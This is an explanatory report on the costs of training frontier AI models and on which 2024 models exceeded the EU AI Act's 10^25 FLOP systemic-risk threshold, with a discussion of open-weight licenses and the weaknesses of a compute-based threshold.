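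Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of research and engineering staff for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Staff made up 29–49% of the total development cost, or 19–33% excluding equity, while energy made up only 2–6%. The staff cost estimates are rough because they rely on the number of people credited on each paper and guesses about how much of their time they spent on the model. Staff costs made up the largest share for Gemini, partly because its paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4.

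GPT-4's amortized hardware cost was about $40 million for the final training run and $90 million for all of development, excluding staff. That may explain why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. The totals exclude the cost of data center buildings and of acquiring training data.

OpenAI's accounts suggest that the final run was an even smaller part of the total in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. These listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running models and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch took that to mean two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024, for a research and development total of $5 billion. About $500 million, or 9.6%, went on the final runs of models released between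 the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that $500 million. Epoch estimates that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, and the midpoints of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million. The $53 million calculated above for GPT-4o's run would equal about 1% of OpenAI's research and development compute for the year. The overall spending figures are uncertain too, because the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter.

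Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public. Final runs made up 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. At all three companies, this spending was more than four times the cost of the final runs, above the top of Cottier and colleagues' range. The two measures differ slightly because company spending includes unreleased models and research for future ones. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently, so their share of the money is larger than their share of the FLOP. Even so, doubling the cost of a 2024 run is probably not enough to account for experiments.

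### The cost trend and the billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Growth at the low and high ends of that interval would put the projection at about $560 million and $2.3 billion, respectively.

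The known 2024 runs were well below this trend. By July 2024, the trend implied a cost of about $130 million, more than twice the amortized estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. In spring 2024, Amodei said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, and in July he said runs of about that cost were already under way. No released model from 2024 has a published cost estimate near $1 billion.

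Training costs caught up with the trend in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that July, took 246 million H100-hours to train and cost $490 million, while the trend implied about $310 million for that date. Epoch got the same $490 million from rental prices of around $2 an hour and from depreciation plus power, though the two methods usually give different figures. The number of chip-hours is uncertain because it rests on vague public statements by xAI.

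Grok 4 is the most expensive run with a published estimate from Epoch, at about half of the projected $1 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the highest value in Epoch's cost field over time and finds that it rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 to July 2026, to about $400 million in 2023 dollars. That is consistent with Grok 4 still holding the record, but the field covers so few models that it could easily miss a more expensive one. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A $1 billion run would be about a tenth of that quarter's spending, so a developer may well have done one without publishing enough for Epoch to estimate its cost.

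## How many 2024 models passed the EU's 10^25 threshold, and which had open weights?

Epoch AI lists 17 models from 2024 as trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, are almost certainly over the threshold. A third open-weight model, Mistral Large 2, probably passed it too. Most of the others are closed models whose developers never published the figures needed to check whether they passed it.

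### What the threshold means

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it for having equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model meets the first condition if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, a copy of the law as of July 27, 2026, marks no changes to this article.

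Developers of these models have to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3% of their global annual turnover. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

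*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. The *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but describe how the Commission intends to enforce the law, add that developers should estimate their compute before the main training run starts. At the speed calculated earlier for Meta's cluster, Llama 3.1 405B would have passed 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days of computing, but under these rules Meta would have had to notify the Commission based on its plans.

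The notification must include the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to produce it. The Commission therefore receives the number that Epoch's staff have to guess for closed models. It must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 protects trade secrets and does not require the list to include compute figures.

Developers can contest the classification when they notify the Commission, but they must prove that their model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk, for example because it scores below the most advanced models on benchmarks. Safeguards are not a valid argument because, in the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case and end only if it accepts the developer's arguments.

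### Which rules apply to a model from 2024?

The chapter on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. Models already on the EU market by then, including any 2024 model released there, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Both the FAQ and *Article 111*, an online guide to the Act's transition rules, give this date. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, still shows the general-purpose chapter applying from August 2025 and lists no new deadline for older models.

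The late deadline could help developers of 2024 models contest the classification. The European Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, not release, and expects that standard to rise. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the frontier in July 2024, but a year later xAI trained Grok 4 with about thirteen times as much compute. By 2027, Meta could reasonably argue that its 2024 model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, which would help developers of models just above 10^25.

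Training compute is cumulative under the Act. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the same company to be part of the same model. The guidelines' annex gives two methods for estimating compute, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture, much like Epoch's two direct methods.

The training compute of a distilled or compressed model includes the compute used for the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary. The summary applies this rule to the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The rule presumably applies to the 10^25 threshold too, because that threshold is also cumulative.

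A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Epoch's estimate for all of Mistral Large's training. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, as might happen with GPT-4o, the limit is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than either amount. Epoch's staff similarly don't count fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B as separate models.

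### Counting the 2024 models

Epoch's list has 33 models, of which four date from 2023, 17 from 2024 and 12 from the first half of 2025. To find them, staff reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware for such runs, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They also searched leaderboards for language models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to be at that scale: GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

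The 17 models from 2024 have these grades:

| Grade in Epoch's list | Number | Models |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 5 | Doubao-pro, GLM-4 (0116), Grok-2, Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
| Low-precision | 9 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4o, Inflection-2.5, Metabrain, Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2 |
| Speculative | 3 | o1, Sora, Veo 2 |

These grades are a poor guide to which models passed the threshold, because the "high-precision" group includes Doubao-pro and GLM-4 (0116), whose estimates rely on unofficial or guessed inputs. A better test is how wrong each estimate would have to be to put the model below 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B are safely above it, since their developers published the parameter and token counts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GLM-4-Plus would stay above it even if benchmark imputation had overestimated their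 compute by its average error, a factor of 2.2. Grok-2 is also likely to be above it, because xAI said the model used more compute than GPT-4. In total, six models have a fairly strong case for having passed the threshold.

The evidence for the others is weaker. The estimates for Doubao-pro and Mistral Large 2 are more than twice the threshold, but their inputs are poor. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would fall below the threshold if their estimates were too high by a factor of 2.2. GLM-4 (0116) is only 20% above the threshold, and Mistral Large and Metabrain are only 10% above. Inflection-2.5 is exactly at 10^25, although the Act requires a model to exceed that amount. Epoch's later, lower estimate for Inflection-2.5 would reduce the 2024 count to 16.

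The three speculative models have no compute figure. Sora and Veo 2, which generate video, are on the list because users preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported training compute was slightly under 10^25. Their developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also had more than enough hardware to pass the threshold. This is weak evidence, because better data or methods could also have produced better video. Epoch's staff included o1 because they reason that OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

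If that model was GPT-4o itself, the Commission would presumably treat GPT-4o and o1 as one model, and Epoch's list would include it twice. The legal definition could also add models to the list. Epoch's staff think o1-mini is probably below 10^25 because it is small, but if OpenAI distilled it from a larger model, the larger model's compute would also count toward o1-mini's total.

Epoch also identified 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. It doesn't separate them by year. Some have estimates whose margin of error includes 10^25. Others have no estimate, but their leaderboard rank and their developer's resources make a run of that size plausible. The video generators Kling and Seedance are in this group. The true number for 2024 could therefore be higher or lower than 17, but benchmark imputation probably overestimates compute, so the count may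 be a few models too high.

The Act may apply to fewer models, because it covers only those on the EU market. A developer can place a model there by offering it through an API, as a download or inside an app. Epoch's list doesn't record where each model is available, so it can't be used to determine whether developers such as ByteDance, Zhipu AI and Saudi Aramco offered theirs in the EU.

The list is also out of date as an overall count. It still had 33 models in late November 2026, none newer than mid-2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* for the regulatory news service MLex, that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

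### Open weights above the threshold

At the end of March 2024, no model with open weights was known to have used close to 10^25 FLOP in training. Rahman and colleagues found that 38 of the 81 models in their dataset were downloadable, but 86% of those had used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, had used the most, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth as much as GPT-4.

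Three much larger open models came out within six weeks that summer: Nemotron-4 340B, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. Llama used ten times as much compute as Falcon-180B and was the first open model with a higher compute estimate than GPT-4, which had come out 16 months earlier. Its estimate also matched the highest for any closed model of 2024, so as far as one can tell from public estimates, open models had briefly caught up in training compute.

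Mistral Large 2 is less certain to have passed the threshold. It has 123 billion parameters, so by operation counting, Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would require about 29 trillion training tokens, nearly twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. Mistral didn't publish the token count, and the model would fall below 10^25 FLOP if it was trained on fewer than about 13.6 trillion tokens.

The three licenses are quite different, according to the notes in *Compute-intensive models*:

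| Model | Commercial use | Epoch's category | Free and open-source under the Commission's guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | allowed | open weights (unrestricted) | probably |
| Llama 3.1 405B | allowed, but companies with over 700 million monthly users need a separate license | open weights (restricted use) | no |
| Mistral Large 2 | requires a separate license for companies that run the model themselves | open weights (non-commercial) | no |

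The last column applies the guidelines and is not a ruling by the Commission. Under the guidelines, anyone must be able to use, modify and redistribute the model freely, apart from conditions such as crediting the developer or some proportionate safety restrictions. The Commission's examples of terms that disqualify a license include research-only terms and limits based on the number of users. The second example describes Meta's license almost exactly. Mistral's arrangement resembles the Commission's example of dual licensing, where academic use is free but commercial use costs money.

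Grok-2 became the fourth model in this group in August 2025, when xAI released its weights under its own license. In 2024, xAI had offered it only as a hosted service.

The European Commission's *Article 53* normally exempts developers of free and open-source models from writing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also don't normally have to appoint a representative there. All three exemptions end if the model poses systemic risk. Every developer, open or closed, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

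For models above 10^25 FLOP, the license makes no difference unless the developer successfully contests the classification. If the Commission accepted that challenge for all three models, Nvidia could probably use the exemptions for Nemotron-4 340B, but Meta and Mistral could not because their licenses are too restrictive.

### Does a fixed threshold miss capable models?

A common objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in December 2024, is a good example. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

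6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5 on the MMLU exam, compared with 88.6 for Llama and 87.2 for GPT-4o. Models on opposite sides of the threshold can therefore have very similar scores, though one exam can't establish that they are equally capable overall, let alone equally risky.

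The case also shows why test scores would be a poor substitute for compute records. If benchmark imputation overestimated DeepSeek-V3's compute by as much as it did DeepSeek-V2's, the estimate would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would wrongly put the model above the threshold.

The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. In the guidelines, it defends its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Using compute for the 10^25 threshold has the further practical advantage that developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, whereas they can only forecast test scores until the model exists.

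The Commission can also impose the extra duties on the developer of a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The duties start when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

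This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission, but for a model below the threshold, like DeepSeek-V3, the Commission would have to identify the model and build a case itself. That would probably happen after release, when many people had downloaded the weights and the Commission could not recall every copy.

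The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Most of the pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi found that the Commission hadn't committed to a change by April.

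Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models that companies have to report, but it would make the problem with efficient models worse. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, for example, would exclude every 2024 model for which Epoch has an estimate. The Commission would then have to rely more on designation, but according to the LexisNexis summary, it has given the criteria for systemic risk lower priority for 2026.
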